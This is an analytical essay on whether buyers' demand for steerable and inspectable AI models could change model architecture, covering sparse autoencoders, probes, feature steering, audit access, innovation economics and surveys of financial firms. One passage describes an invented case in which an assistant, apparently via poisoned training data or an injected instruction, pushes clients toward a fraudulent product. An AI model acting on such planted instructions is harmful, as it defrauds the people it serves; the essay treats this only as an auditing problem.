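# Commercial demand for AI models that can be steered and inspected

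## What a buyer of control and inspection can buy

Companies that use AI models want to settle in advance how a model behaves, and many also want to find out afterwards why it behaved as it did. A steerable model is one whose behaviour people can change predictably by instructing it, training it further or editing its internal states. An inspectable model is one whose internal states a user or an auditor can examine, as well as its inputs and outputs. A few young companies now sell tools for looking inside models, and at least one builds models that are meant to be readable from the start. Goodfire, one of the toolmakers, writes in its funding announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, that its customers want to be able to design, edit and debug models before trusting them with important work. It is much less clear whether enough buyers want this, and would pay enough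 for it, to change how developers build models. Demand is hard to judge partly because "control" and "inspection" cover several different goods.

Suppose a bank runs a customer-service assistant on a large language model. The assistant answers questions about cards, fees and lost passwords, but it must not give investment advice, because unlicensed advice can break the law. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, a page of instructions from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, uses a similar example of a bank that wants its assistant to avoid the topic of investments.

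### What there is to see inside a model

While the assistant processes a customer's message, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and the last of them determine the next word of the reply. Legibility is how well people can read what a model represents and computes in its activations, and it is poor for an ordinary language model. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2025), by two quantitative analysts at Barclays writing in their own names, gives the standard explanation. A language model stores far more concepts than it has neurons, so it packs many concepts into the same activations. A single neuron may therefore respond to several unrelated things, and the bank should not expect to find one neuron for "investment advice".

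The concept may still exist in the model as a pattern across many neurons. When a pattern of activations corresponds to a concept that people can name, researchers call it a feature. A popular tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first while leaving the first unchanged. It takes a list of activations, x, and rewrites it as a much longer list, h, in which nearly every entry is zero. Then it tries to rebuild the original from that list, producing an approximation x′. In Tatsat and Shater's version, training minimises

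‖x − x′‖² + α‖h‖₁

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises large values in h, which pushes most of them to zero, and α sets the weight of this penalty. The SAE therefore describes each state of the model as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025), which applies the method to economic and financial text, the dictionary has 131,072 entries, on subjects from finance to cooking.

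The features an SAE finds come without names. Tatsat and Shater describe the usual remedy, in which another AI model reads the passages where a feature is most active and proposes a label such as "references to London". *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) mentions a second method, which is to intervene on the feature and observe the effect on the model. This is a more demanding check, because a label can fit the top passages and still be wrong about what the feature does. Researchers also disagree about how much SAEs find. In his essay *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024, revised March 2026), Adebayo objects that SAEs produce different features when trained from different random starting points, and that randomised SAEs match properly trained ones on several common tests. Adebayo runs Guide Labs, a company with a rival approach, so he has a reason to press these objections,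 but they are serious for anyone who hopes to sell a list of features as an account of a model's reasoning.

The two most important tools for the bank are probes and feature steering. A probe is a small classifier that detects from a model's activations whether a given concept or behaviour is present. The bank would train one on activations from conversations with and without investment advice, which does not require an SAE. Feature steering means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model runs to change its output, and here the bank would turn down the investment advice feature. Steering is useful only to the extent that the model has intervenability, which is the ability to change a specific internal part and get the intended change in behaviour. Intervenability is poor if, for example, turning down the advice feature also makes the assistant evasive about savings accounts.

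All of this happens to a finished model. An inherently interpretable model has an architecture (the plan of its layers and connections) or a training method that forces it to compute through readable concepts. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B is an example. Adebayo writes that it breaks each prediction into contributions from about 33,000 concepts that the company supervised in training, about 100,000 that the model learned itself, and a residual. The residual matters to a buyer because whatever passes through it has no concept attached.

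### Control, audit trails and feature editing

The bank may want to control the assistant's behaviour so that it doesn't discuss investments. It may want an audit trail, a record that lets someone reconstruct later what the system did and on what basis. Or it may want to edit the model's features directly. Text-level tools (prompts, filters, logs, tests and reviewing models) work only on what goes into and comes out of a model. They compete with internal tools for the first two uses and are a rough substitute for the third.

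| What the bank buys | With text-level tools | From the model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| Control over behaviour | An instruction in the prompt; a filter that checks every question and answer for the topic | A probe that raises an alarm when the advice concept is active; steering that weakens it |
| Audit trail | Logs of prompts, answers, retrieved documents and model versions | A stored record of which features were active during each answer |
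| Direct editing of features | No equivalent; a rewritten prompt may produce the same behaviour | Finding the feature behind an error and changing its strength |

Text-level control is already an ordinary product. In AWS's service, the bank names the forbidden topic, defines it in at most 200 characters and can add up to five sample phrases, such as "Should I invest in gold?" The service compares customers' messages and the assistant's replies with the definition, and returns a fixed message instead when it finds a match. The bank can also have it report matches without blocking them. AWS tells customers not to write exceptions into a definition, so a bank that wants its assistant to explain the bank's own bonds but never recommend them has to make that distinction elsewhere, probably in the prompt. The filter also doesn't check the reasoning text that some models write before they answer.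 But it needs no access to the model's activations, and AWS offers the same safeguards across the models it hosts, so the bank could replace its model and keep the filter.

A probe might do better because it reads the model's internal state, not just the wording of the answer. An assistant can recommend a fund without using any word that looks like advice. How often that happens, and how often the probe would catch it, would have to be measured. A bank that wants only control has no reason to prefer one tool over the other except how well it works.

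The balance is less lopsided for audit trails. Suppose a customer complains that a bank's assistant talked her into a fund. The bank needs a record of what she asked, what the assistant replied, which documents it looked up and which version of the model was running. Snowflake's *AI Transparency* claims that the transparency failures that hurt organisations most happen because nobody kept such records. Snowflake sells data-management software, so it has a commercial interest in this claim. If the claim is even roughly right, buyers can solve much of what they call a transparency problem without interpretability research.

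*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses an invented case to show the limits of logs. A regulated advisory firm rents an assistant from an outside supplier. Over several weeks the assistant begins to push clients towards a fraudulent product, and it eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm can compare its logs, prompts, retrieved documents and records of the assistant's actions, and replay the parts of the system that it controls. This may well expose a corrupted document or an instruction that an attacker slipped into a conversation, but it cannot show whether somebody poisoned the model's training data. The supplier can test for that because it holds the training data and the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). A regulator who sees only the outputs has to guess at the cause with much lower confidence.

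So a model's activations could add useful information to the record, but only if someone decides beforehand to save them. They exist only briefly while the model runs, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that systems rarely keep them. Products that would fill this gap have begun to appear. Daily Tribune's *Dataiku brings transparency to enterprise* (2026) describes Kiji Inspector, a free tool from the business-software company Dataiku. It applies an SAE to NVIDIA's open models so that a company can trace how an AI agent reached a decision. The article reads like the company's announcement and reports no test of whether the traces are correct.

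Auditors can also learn a good deal by querying a model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that AI systems suit this kind of audit unusually well because an auditor can put the same query to a model repeatedly, which is hard to do with a hiring manager, and the answers show how the system would behave in practice. The paper treats query access as the minimum an auditor should have. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that rigorous audits need more. Both can be right, and a bank's regulator may accept the minimum for a long time.

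Direct editing is the one purchase that depends entirely on a model's internals. IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* describes another imaginary bank, whose assistant recommends the right product 99% of the time and a rival's similarly named product the other 1%. The bank uploads the bad answers to a tool called vLLM-Hook, which traces the connections that seem responsible and then applies a correction. IBM reports no measurements, so the example explains what the tool is for but isn't evidence that it works. Tatsat and Shater claim more broadly that adjusting internals spares a bank much of the work of rewriting prompts and retraining. If that holds up, editing competes with text-level tools on cost. The bank wants the rival's product to stop appearing, and it will pay for an edit if that is cheaper or cleaner than the alternatives, or if someone in compliance insists on locating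 the fault.

### Who can reach the internals

Most companies that use AI could not buy these internal tools today even if they wanted to. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* sorts access into grades. Black-box access lets a user send inputs and study outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inner workings, for instance some activations or the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access includes the weights, the activations and the ability to train the model further. (Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" for something else, a company that holds the logs and prompts of its own system but none of the model's internals. They consider this the most common position in practice.)

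Like many buyers, a bank that rents a closed model through an interface has plenty of records but no access to the model's activations. Specialists may not get activations either. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced models, listed what OpenAI supplied for an outside evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol: two versions of the model, its unedited chain of thought (the working text it writes before answering) and some documents. OpenAI provided the models and the chain of thought through an interface, and the list includes no activations.

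Some outsiders get deeper access by invitation. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside assessors, including Goodfire, would work on its internal models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training runs, and their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own research staff. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) complains that nobody has defined the "deep access" Goodfire is to have. However it is defined, this access serves OpenAI and does not let a bank that rents its models see their internals.

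The other route is an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer publishes, so that anyone who runs it can reach its internals. IBM states that vLLM-Hook works only on such models. It cites a count by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which 84 of the 150 highest-performing language models are open-weight, but only one of those is in the top ten. A table in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) shows which developers had published weights as of November 2025. Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai had published the weights of frontier models, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Alibaba had published only those of non-frontier models. The table lists no published weights for Anthropic. New releases will have made some of those entries out of date, but a bank that insists on seeing activations probably still has to give up most of the strongest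 models.

The possible buyers of tools that work on a model's internals are therefore model developers, hosts that rent out open-weight models, and firms that run or train their own models. Goodfire aims its product, Silico, at companies that are "training or fine-tuning an AI model". Banks can be such firms. Tatsat and Shater did their experiments on GPT-2 and Gemma, both open-weight, and in October 2026 they discussed their method for monitoring AI through its internals on a podcast for the trade publication Risk.net (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*). This is good evidence that specialists at a bank are interested in such tools, but weak evidence that the bank has a budget for them.

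This boundary is partly a business decision. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* describes an arrangement in which outsiders can run any analysis they like on a model but can't copy its parameters. A closed provider could sell its customers something similar. The provider could also run probes itself and advertise a better-behaved assistant. The bank would then be paying for control, and the provider, rather than the bank, would have the use for legibility.

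### From wanting control to changing the architecture

A bank that pays for a topic filter shows demand for control but not for legibility, because the filter would work just as well on a model no one could read. Buyers would show demand for legibility if they chose, or paid extra for, a tool that works on the model's internals when a decent text-level tool was available. Surveys are weak evidence because respondents can ask for transparency without giving anything up. Experiments that make people trade transparency against accuracy or price are better. Spending records help if they separate internal tools from filters and logging. Controlled tests that compare steering and probes with prompts and filters also help, because a bank with no special interest in model internals will switch only if the internal tools work better or cost less. The law can also create demand for legibility directly,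 as when it requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit.

Even if the bank pays for legibility, the developer of its model may have no reason to build anything differently. Researchers train an SAE on an existing model without changing it, and Goodfire advertises that Silico works on all types of AI models. The market for such tools could grow very large without any change to the models' architecture.

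Demand will put pressure on model architecture only if buyers find after-the-fact explanations inadequate and turn down an otherwise better model because they cannot read it, or if developers expect buyers to do so and design accordingly. Developers' statements about their motives are evidence of this, but they deserve less weight because they are easy to make. How well readable models perform also matters, because it determines how much quality a buyer gives up by choosing one. Adebayo claims that Steerling-8B performs within range of models trained on 1.5 to 7 times as much data. If outsiders confirm this, the loss would be modest at eight billion parameters, but that would not show that anyone is willing to accept it. Even a large number of downloads would not show this, because Guide Labs gives the model's weights away.

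## When buyers' demand changes how models are built

In the 1960s and 1970s, many innovation researchers came to believe that market demand decides what companies invent. This view, called demand-pull, implies that developers will build models people can inspect once enough customers want them. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed the studies behind demand-pull and found that they did not establish it. Most of the studies defined demand so loosely that it included influences that have little to do with markets. Mowery and Rosenberg also criticized some of the studies for examining how products spread instead of why people invented them.

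The same confusion can easily arise with legible AI. A bank's wish to see inside a model counts as demand only if the bank would pay for it. Even a bank that is ready to pay cannot buy what nobody knows how to make, and Mowery and Rosenberg conclude that supply and demand are both crucial. In *Technology push and demand pull perspectives in innovation studies*, Di Stefano, Gambardella and Verona (2012) examined the most influential articles on the subject and stressed that firms need the right competences to match a technology to demand. If that is right, the first legible models should come from firms that already know how to build them, even if the keenest customers are elsewhere.

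### Why a minority of buyers may get little

Directed technical change, a theory of which kinds of technology attract research, helps explain how demand affects a property that only some buyers value. Demand-pull explains little about such a property. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes two forces that depend on the supply of factors of production, such as labour. The market-size effect draws research towards technologies that can be used with abundant factors, and the price effect draws it towards scarce and therefore expensive ones. The strength of these effects depends on how easily one factor can replace another. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) also counts consumer demand as part of market size.

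If one buyer in five cares about legibility, the market-size effect gives developers more reason to build for the other four. Logs and filters already meet part of the minority's need, which limits what anyone will pay for a legible model. Without such substitutes, the price effect would help the minority, because developers could charge a great deal for a scarce good.

The best evidence that research follows revenue comes from other industries. *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015) estimated that a 10% larger drug market leads to about 2.3% more innovation, or one new chemical entity for each additional $2.5 billion of revenue. Other estimates for the same industry are many times higher, so the figure should not be applied to AI. The more useful lesson is that new products need a lot of revenue to support them, and a group of buyers who spend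 far less than that may get nothing.

Early leads can also grow. In Acemoglu's 2023 model, the number of new technologies in a field, N, depends on the number of scientists working there, S. His equation simplifies to

N = η × S^(1/(1 − δ))

where η is the productivity of research in the field and δ, which runs from 0 to just under 1, measures how much scientists gain from having others in the same field. When δ is 0, nine times as many scientists produce nine times as many inventions. When δ is 0.5, they produce 81 times as many. In the version of the model that runs over time, past advances make further advances in the same field easier. Acemoglu estimated the strength of this effect for automation, medicine and cars, and nobody should assume that any of those numbers fits AI architectures. But if most researchers work on the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models,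 a readable alternative could fall behind for reasons that have nothing to do with its merits.

The effect of buyers' demand also depends on when it arrives. *A dynamic model of process and product innovation* (Utterback and Abernathy, 1975) linked the kind of innovation a firm pursues to its basis of competition and the stage its production process has reached. Utterback describes these stages in *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries*. At first, products vary widely and nobody is sure which qualities matter most. Legibility could become one of those qualities during this period. Later a dominant design emerges and products become standardised, as home refrigerators did around the sealed refrigeration unit. The product and its production process are then so closely linked that even a small change is expensive. Research shifts from new products to better production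 processes, which Murmann and Frenken (2006) describe as one of the central ideas in writing on dominant designs.

If the transformer is a dominant design, an architecture built for legibility has arrived late. Utterback expects most innovations in a mature industry to come from equipment suppliers, because they gain more from them than manufacturers do. Legibility may therefore come from companies like Goodfire, which looks rather like such a supplier. The comparison with factories is imperfect, though, because Utterback drew his examples from goods such as canned food and diesel locomotives, while AI developers train new models often and could change the design each time. They would still have to replace software and working habits built around the transformer.

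### When a buyer would switch

These theories give a direction but no threshold. A simple condition supplies one. A buyer picks the legible model if the value it puts on inspection, less what text-level tools already supply, exceeds the capability it loses plus any difference in price:

v(1 − s) > cV + p

Here v is the yearly value of full inspection to the buyer, s is the share of that value that text-level tools supply, V is the yearly value of the ordinary model, c is the fraction of V lost by switching, and p is the extra price. A developer will build a separate legible model if the total extra margin from buyers who would switch exceeds the fixed cost of building and maintaining it.

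In an invented example, 1,000 buyers each get $1m of value a year from a model. Of these, 200 value inspection at $100,000 a year, and the other 800 do not value it. Text-level tools supply 70% of what the 200 want, so a legible model would add only $30,000 a year for each of them. If that model is 5% less capable, switching costs each buyer $50,000 a year, so nobody switches even at the same price. If it is 1% less capable, switching costs $10,000, and each of the 200 gains $20,000 overall. A developer could therefore charge them at most $20,000 extra each, or $4m a year in total. That might pay for a small model or some extra training of an existing one, but not for building and maintaining a second frontier model.

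The table changes one figure at a time and starts from the version with a 1% loss.

| Figure changed | New value | Gain left to each interested buyer | Most the developer could collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $20,000 | $4m |
| Capability loss | 2% | $10,000 | $2m |
| Capability loss | 3% | $0 | $0 |
| Share supplied by text-level tools | 50% | $40,000 | $8m |
| Share supplied by text-level tools | 90% | $0 | $0 |
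| Value of inspection | $50,000 | $5,000 | $1m |
| Value of inspection | $200,000 | $50,000 | $10m |
| Interested buyers | 400 | $20,000 | $8m |
| Value of the ordinary model | $2m | $10,000 | $2m |

For small changes, the quality of the text-level tools matters most. If their share rises by a tenth, from 70% to 77%, the developer's $4m falls by 35%. A tenth more value on inspection adds 15%, a tenth more interested buyers adds 10%, and a capability loss that is a tenth larger lowers the total by only 5%. But the capability loss is the figure a buyer is least likely to know to within a tenth, and the whole market disappears if the loss rises from 1% to 5%. Measured losses for readable models differ by task and by method, and a buyer who moves from a closed model to a legible open-weight one may lose more capability than the architecture alone would take away. *Brokerage in the Black Box*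 (2026) cites a lag of five to twelve months between open and proprietary models on benchmarks.

As ordinary models become more useful, a 1% loss costs a buyer more dollars, so the value the buyer places on inspection has to grow at the same rate to offset it. If prices are equal, a buyer in the example will accept a 1% loss only if inspection is worth more than about 3.3% of what the whole model is worth to it. For a 5% loss, the threshold is nearly 17%.

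Average valuations can also obscure strong demand from a few buyers. Suppose that 50 buyers value inspection at $400,000 each and everyone else is indifferent. The total is the same $20m as before. At a 5% loss, none of the original 200 buyers would switch, but each of these 50 would still gain $70,000, so the developer could collect $3.5m. A few buyers with a pressing need may therefore give developers more reason to build legible models than many buyers with a mild preference.

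A new company could gain more than the $4m, since it would win whole contracts and not just the premium. Its costs are also higher, because it must build an entire model that comes within 1% of the best. Established developers can cut their prices to keep the 200 buyers, and if price competition goes far enough, the new company is left with little more than the $20,000 advantage it started with.

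### Three routes from demand to legibility

So far buyers have chosen between an opaque model and a legible one. But developers would rather not maintain two models, so one might consider making its only model legible. If that reduced capability by 1%, the 200 interested buyers would gain $6m a year in extra inspection, but all 1,000 buyers would lose $10,000 of capability each, or $10m in total, for a net loss of $4m a year. The change would create value only if the capability loss were below 0.6%, and to profit from it the developer would probably have to charge the 200 more than everyone else.

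Buyers can also add tools to an opaque model. In the example, suppose a toolmaker sells probes and SAEs that raise the share of inspection value supplied from 70% to 90%. Each of the 200 buyers gains $20,000 of inspection value, so the toolmaker can collect up to $4m. A legible model would then give each buyer only another $10,000 of inspection value, which equals the cost of a 1% capability loss, so buyers would have no reason to switch. Their spending on legibility would have removed the pressure to change the architecture.

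Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, present a formal model that fits this route well. Two firms sell an AI-based product, such as loans decided by an algorithm. Each firm chooses how to explain the decisions, then the product's quality, then its price. Customers differ in how much they value quality and explanations. Mohammadi and colleagues find that a firm needs quality before it can profit from explanations, even in a market that values explanations more than quality. They also find that unregulated firms may do best by matching each other's level of explanation while using different methods. Explanations can then become common without giving either firm much advantage. But the researchers assume that explanation methods cost nothing to adopt, because free software packages exist. That is reasonable for software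 added to a finished AI model, but much less so for a new architecture, where cost is the main obstacle.

The remaining route needs no outside demand, because developers may want legibility for themselves. It helps them find faults, avoid failed training runs or prevent expensive incidents. Utterback points out that one firm's product is often part of another firm's production process, and here the product and the process can be inside the same company. In the example, a developer that makes its only model legible has to cover a loss of $4m a year. If reading its own model saves more than that, the change is worthwhile even if no customer pays a premium. The developer can also test the methods on its own model instead of relying on a seller's claims.

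The developer can also add tools to an opaque model, and they may save just as much. When interpretability does affect an architecture, the new design isn't necessarily easier to interpret. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) gives the example of induction heads, a mechanism researchers found in transformers that helps a model pick up patterns from its input text. Earlier state-space models, a rival family of architectures, lacked such a mechanism. According to the paper, the discovery directly influenced Mamba, a newer state-space model that is more selective about what it keeps in memory. This gain in capability gives a developer a good reason to fund interpretability research, but a buyer who wants to inspect Mamba still needs tools to do it.

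### Buyers who cannot check, and buyers who can insist

The condition assumes that a buyer knows what it is getting. A bank can test whether a model answers correctly, but it will find it much harder to tell whether the concepts shown on a screen are the ones the model used. Suppose unfaithful readings are worthless, and each of the 200 buyers believes there is an even chance that the readings are faithful. The extra inspection is then worth $15,000 instead of $30,000, and subtracting $10,000 for the 1% capability loss leaves $5,000. A buyer whose confidence falls below one in three will not switch.

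This can drive out honest sellers. George Akerlof described the problem in 1970 using the example of used cars. When buyers cannot tell good cars from bad, they pay a price based on average quality, and the owners of good cars stop selling. A developer who has accepted a less capable model in order to produce faithful readings faces the same problem if a rival can attach plausible labels to an ordinary model. Utterback similarly observes that better performance becomes less likely in maturing industries unless customers can easily evaluate and compare it. Buyers can test a model's intervenability, but the test will not show what the model computes outside its named concepts.

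A buyer may also value a model that can be steered and inspected at less than it is worth to society. If a bank's AI assistant treats some customers unfairly, many of the benefits of finding out go to those customers, and the bank may count only the benefits that affect its profits. Acemoglu treats such external effects as one of the main reasons markets direct research badly. He also suggests that researchers may favour work that is exciting or good for their reputations, and gives the pursuit of human-level AI as a possible example. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that market incentives alone will not make companies disclose enough and that regulation is needed. A legal duty, such as the one that requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, makes the buyer also count the cost of breaking the law.

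A large buyer can also change how models are built. The ordinary buyer in the example would pay a premium of at most $20,000, but a buyer who refuses to purchase any opaque model puts its entire contract at stake. If that contract brings in more than $4m of profit a year, the developer has a reason to make its only model legible, and every other customer receives the same model. This is probably the best argument that a minority of buyers could change architecture. But the threat works only if the buyer is willing to go without the best model, and the developer would still look for a cheaper way to keep the contract.

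Smaller buyers can try to act together. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) concerns a coalition of local governments that asks AI vendors to complete a standard factsheet about their systems. It includes interview questions about what would make the form worth a vendor's time, such as badges, a preferred listing in a marketplace or faster contracts. Buyers who could shut out vendors that refuse would hardly need to offer rewards. Vendors also write the factsheets themselves, so they can complete one without changing the model or showing anyone its activations. For a group of buyers to affect architecture, their contracts would have to require something that neither paperwork nor an added tool could provide.

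## What buyers say they want and what they give up for it

Most surveys measure whether explainability matters to firms, but not how much money or capability they would give up for it. A few experiments do include such a trade-off, but their participants were members of the public, not companies' buyers.

### How many firms act on explainability

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,993 people in 105 countries online between 25 June and 29 July 2025 for its annual AI survey, *The state of AI in 2025* (2025). Among the 1,753 whose organisations used AI, 14% reported a negative consequence connected with explainability in the past year. Only inaccuracy was more common, reported by nearly a third. Yet 28% said their organisations were working on explainability, compared with 54% for inaccuracy and 51% for cybersecurity.

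It is hard to know what the 14% experienced, because explainability is a property of a system rather than an event that can be counted, like an inaccurate answer. One respondent may have been thinking of a customer who demanded a reason, and another of a pilot project that the risk department stopped.

For *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), McKinsey also surveyed people at about 500 organisations who are responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk or investment decisions. They answered in December 2025 and January 2026, and none were from China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review from the university's institute for human-centred AI, gives the survey's results for each risk. The last column below is the second figure divided by the first.

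| Risk | Consider it relevant | Actively mitigate it | Mitigating per 100 who consider it relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 96 |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 85 |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% | 84 |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% | 81 |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44% | 29% | 66 |
| Explainability | 36% | 23% | 64 |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% | 73 |

Explainability does poorly on both measures. But the gap between worry and action is almost as wide for autonomous or unintended actions, which are a problem of control, so it doesn't prove that firms are especially indifferent to legibility. A firm that wants explanations but can't find a tool worth buying would look the same in the survey as a firm that doesn't care. Firms may not know what to do about either problem. In the same survey, 59% named gaps in knowledge and training as a main obstacle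 to responsible AI measures, and 38% named technical limitations.

In the previous round, 40% considered explainability relevant and 26% were acting on it. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* reports that the earlier sample included more than 750 leaders. If both samples were random, the four-point drop in relevance would have a standard error of about 2.8 points, so it could easily be chance. The rise in concern about inaccuracy, from 60% to 74%, is about five standard errors and probably isn't chance. As firms used AI more, they became more concerned about inaccuracy, but there is no sign that they became more concerned about explainability.

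*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the newest edition of McKinsey's annual series, surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. It still lists explainability as a risk, but when it compares the 92 respondents whose firms profit most from AI with everyone else, it highlights two other risks that these firms are much more likely to manage: the use of AI to exploit technical vulnerabilities, and unauthorised or unintended action. A company can work on both without inspecting a model's internal activations.

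McKinsey ran all these surveys and sells advice on the problems they describe, so it benefits from finding that companies neglect AI risks. It has less obvious reason to rank explainability below privacy or cybersecurity, so the ranking is more trustworthy than that finding.

The evidence that buyers want control is stronger. Stanford HAI reports that 62% of respondents named security and risk concerns as a main obstacle to fully scaling AI agents, and 36% named gaps in tools and controls for responsible AI. The second figure covers filters and permission systems as well as probes. Among organisations with at least $30 billion in revenue, 41% expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI, which also includes specialist staff and legal services.

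### What UK financial firms mean by an explanation

Two UK financial regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, surveyed 118 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). They asked how well each firm understood the AI technologies in its operations, whether it had built them or bought them. Of the firms that used AI or planned to, 46% said they had only partial understanding and 34% said they had complete understanding. Understanding was partial mainly because firms knew less about models from outside suppliers than about their own.

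Of these firms that use AI, 81% applied some explainability method, and more than half used at least three. The most popular were feature importance (72%) and Shapley values (64%). A "feature" here is an input variable, such as a customer's income, not a pattern of activations. Feature importance ranks the variables by how much they contribute to the model's predictions. The Shapley method looks at one prediction, measures how much it changes when a given variable is added to each possible combination of the others, and averages the changes.

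An analyst can do this kind of calculation by varying a model's inputs and recording its outputs, without access to its internals. Many of the models in the survey had no activations to read. The most common type, with 32% of use cases, was gradient boosting, which adds together the results of many small decision trees. Transformers made up 10%. The 81% figure is therefore evidence that explanations are routine in finance, but almost no evidence of demand for access to the internals of neural networks.

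The firms were answering their own regulators, and the Bank thanks their supervisors for supporting the survey. Firms in that position have a strong reason to report using many explanation methods and much less reason to admit to partial understanding. That makes the 46% figure for partial understanding more believable than the 81% figure for explanation methods.

The best evidence of demand in the 2024 survey comes from a question about what holds AI back. "Appropriate transparency and explainability" was a large constraint for 16% of firms and a medium one for 38%, or 54% combined. Safety, security and robustness was a large constraint for 19% and a medium one for 32%, or 51% combined. These answers are better evidence than a list of worries because a constraint implies that the firm is going without something useful. They don't show whether firms lack a view of the model's internals, a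 better document from the supplier or a clearer rule from the regulator.

The regulators published a fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts generative AI at 56% of the systems that firms reported. Outside suppliers provided 39% of all systems and 53% of those with the greatest impact on the firm. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions had changed since 2024, and that most of the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses. Even so, the trend is awkward for anyone who relies on the older methods, because a chatbot's prompt isn't a fixed list of variables like income and age, and more than half of the most important systems now come from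 outside suppliers.

Some firms in this position have asked for a different standard instead of deeper access. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes three roundtables held with banks and insurers in late 2025. Several participants argued that the traditional emphasis on a model's inner workings was no longer tenable for increasingly complex AI. They wanted risk managers to rely more on testing, monitoring and guardrails. The summary uses "inner workings" to mean how inputs map to outputs, so the standard these firms found too demanding did not require anyone to read activations.

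The AI Consortium, a forum that the Bank and the FCA chair, has moved in the same direction. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), a working group on generative AI reported in June 2026 that it had defined explainability by outcomes, such as whether a system behaves as intended. In its case study, firms meet the definition with human review, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) and auditable records of decisions. All of these are text-level tools or office procedures. The participants included regulated firms, which prefer standards they can meet, so the definition can't be taken as a neutral statement of what would be useful.

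Firms complain about opacity. At the AI Consortium's February meeting, one group described how little firms can see of a supplier's model design, performance changes and update schedules. A supplier could fix much of this by giving notice of changes and publishing test results. Addressing the complaint about model design would take more than that, but knowing a model's design is still far short of being able to read its activations.

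### Who uses explanations inside a company

The people who want an explanation are often not the people who sign the contract. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) reports two sets of interviews. In the first, Fiddler Labs, which sells software for monitoring and explaining models, led about twenty hour-long conversations at technology and financial firms about what data scientists wanted from explanation tools. The second set, the core of the paper, covered about thirty people, a third of whom worked for non-profits, in roughly twenty organisations. The interviewers asked whether the organisation used explanations, what type, and how it decided when to use them.

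Most of the explanations in use served machine-learning engineers debugging their own models, and few reached the people affected by the models' decisions. The sample is small, and the proportions may have changed since the interviews, which took place years before companies began renting large language models. The engineers' motive probably still holds. To find a fault, they need an explanation that is true of the model, because a plausible but false one wastes their time. A manager who needs something to show a customer or an auditor may never find out that an explanation is false.

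This fits the idea that developers may want legibility for themselves even if no customer pays extra for it. It also suggests that a survey of chief executives or compliance officers could miss the keenest users. But engineers at a bank that rents a closed model can't debug it. The bank may have had a use for explanations when it built its own credit models, and lost most of it when it moved to a rented assistant.

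### What buyers compare when they choose a model

A technology chief comparing models will find a lot of information about capability and very little about anything else. Stanford HAI checked which test results developers publish for seven well-known models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Almost all have results on the usual tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. Most results are missing for the nine tests of safety and responsibility, and only Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two. None of the nine measures how legible a model is to people, so buyers who care about legibility have no score to compare.

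Developers may be leaving out what customers don't ask for, or what is difficult to measure. Stanford HAI points out that qualities such as fairness depend heavily on the setting. Either way, buyers can compare capability much more easily when choosing a model. UK financial firms apply similar measures after the purchase. In 2024, when the Bank of England and the FCA asked how firms monitored their models' effectiveness, 88% of those using AI named accuracy and related measures, 74% operational efficiency, and 72% robustness and stability. Interpretability appeared elsewhere in the survey, as one of the factors firms consider when judging a model's complexity.

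Price matters as well. In the 2026 survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, a fifth of respondents said their organisations were limiting their use of AI because of operating costs. Nearly a third said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it in-house with AI coding tools. A legible model that costs more to run would be hard to sell to the first group, and the second group could build simple monitoring software instead of buying it.

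Contracts reveal more than questionnaires, because a buyer that insists on one term may have to concede another. In its account of the 2026 UK survey, Lewis Silkin, a law firm that stands to gain work from more complicated AI contracts, lists the points getting increasing attention in negotiations with AI suppliers. They include audit and oversight rights, and transparency about training data, model behaviour and limitations. These demands put real pressure on suppliers to be open, but a supplier can satisfy most of them with documents and test results, and an audit right covers activations only if the contract includes them.

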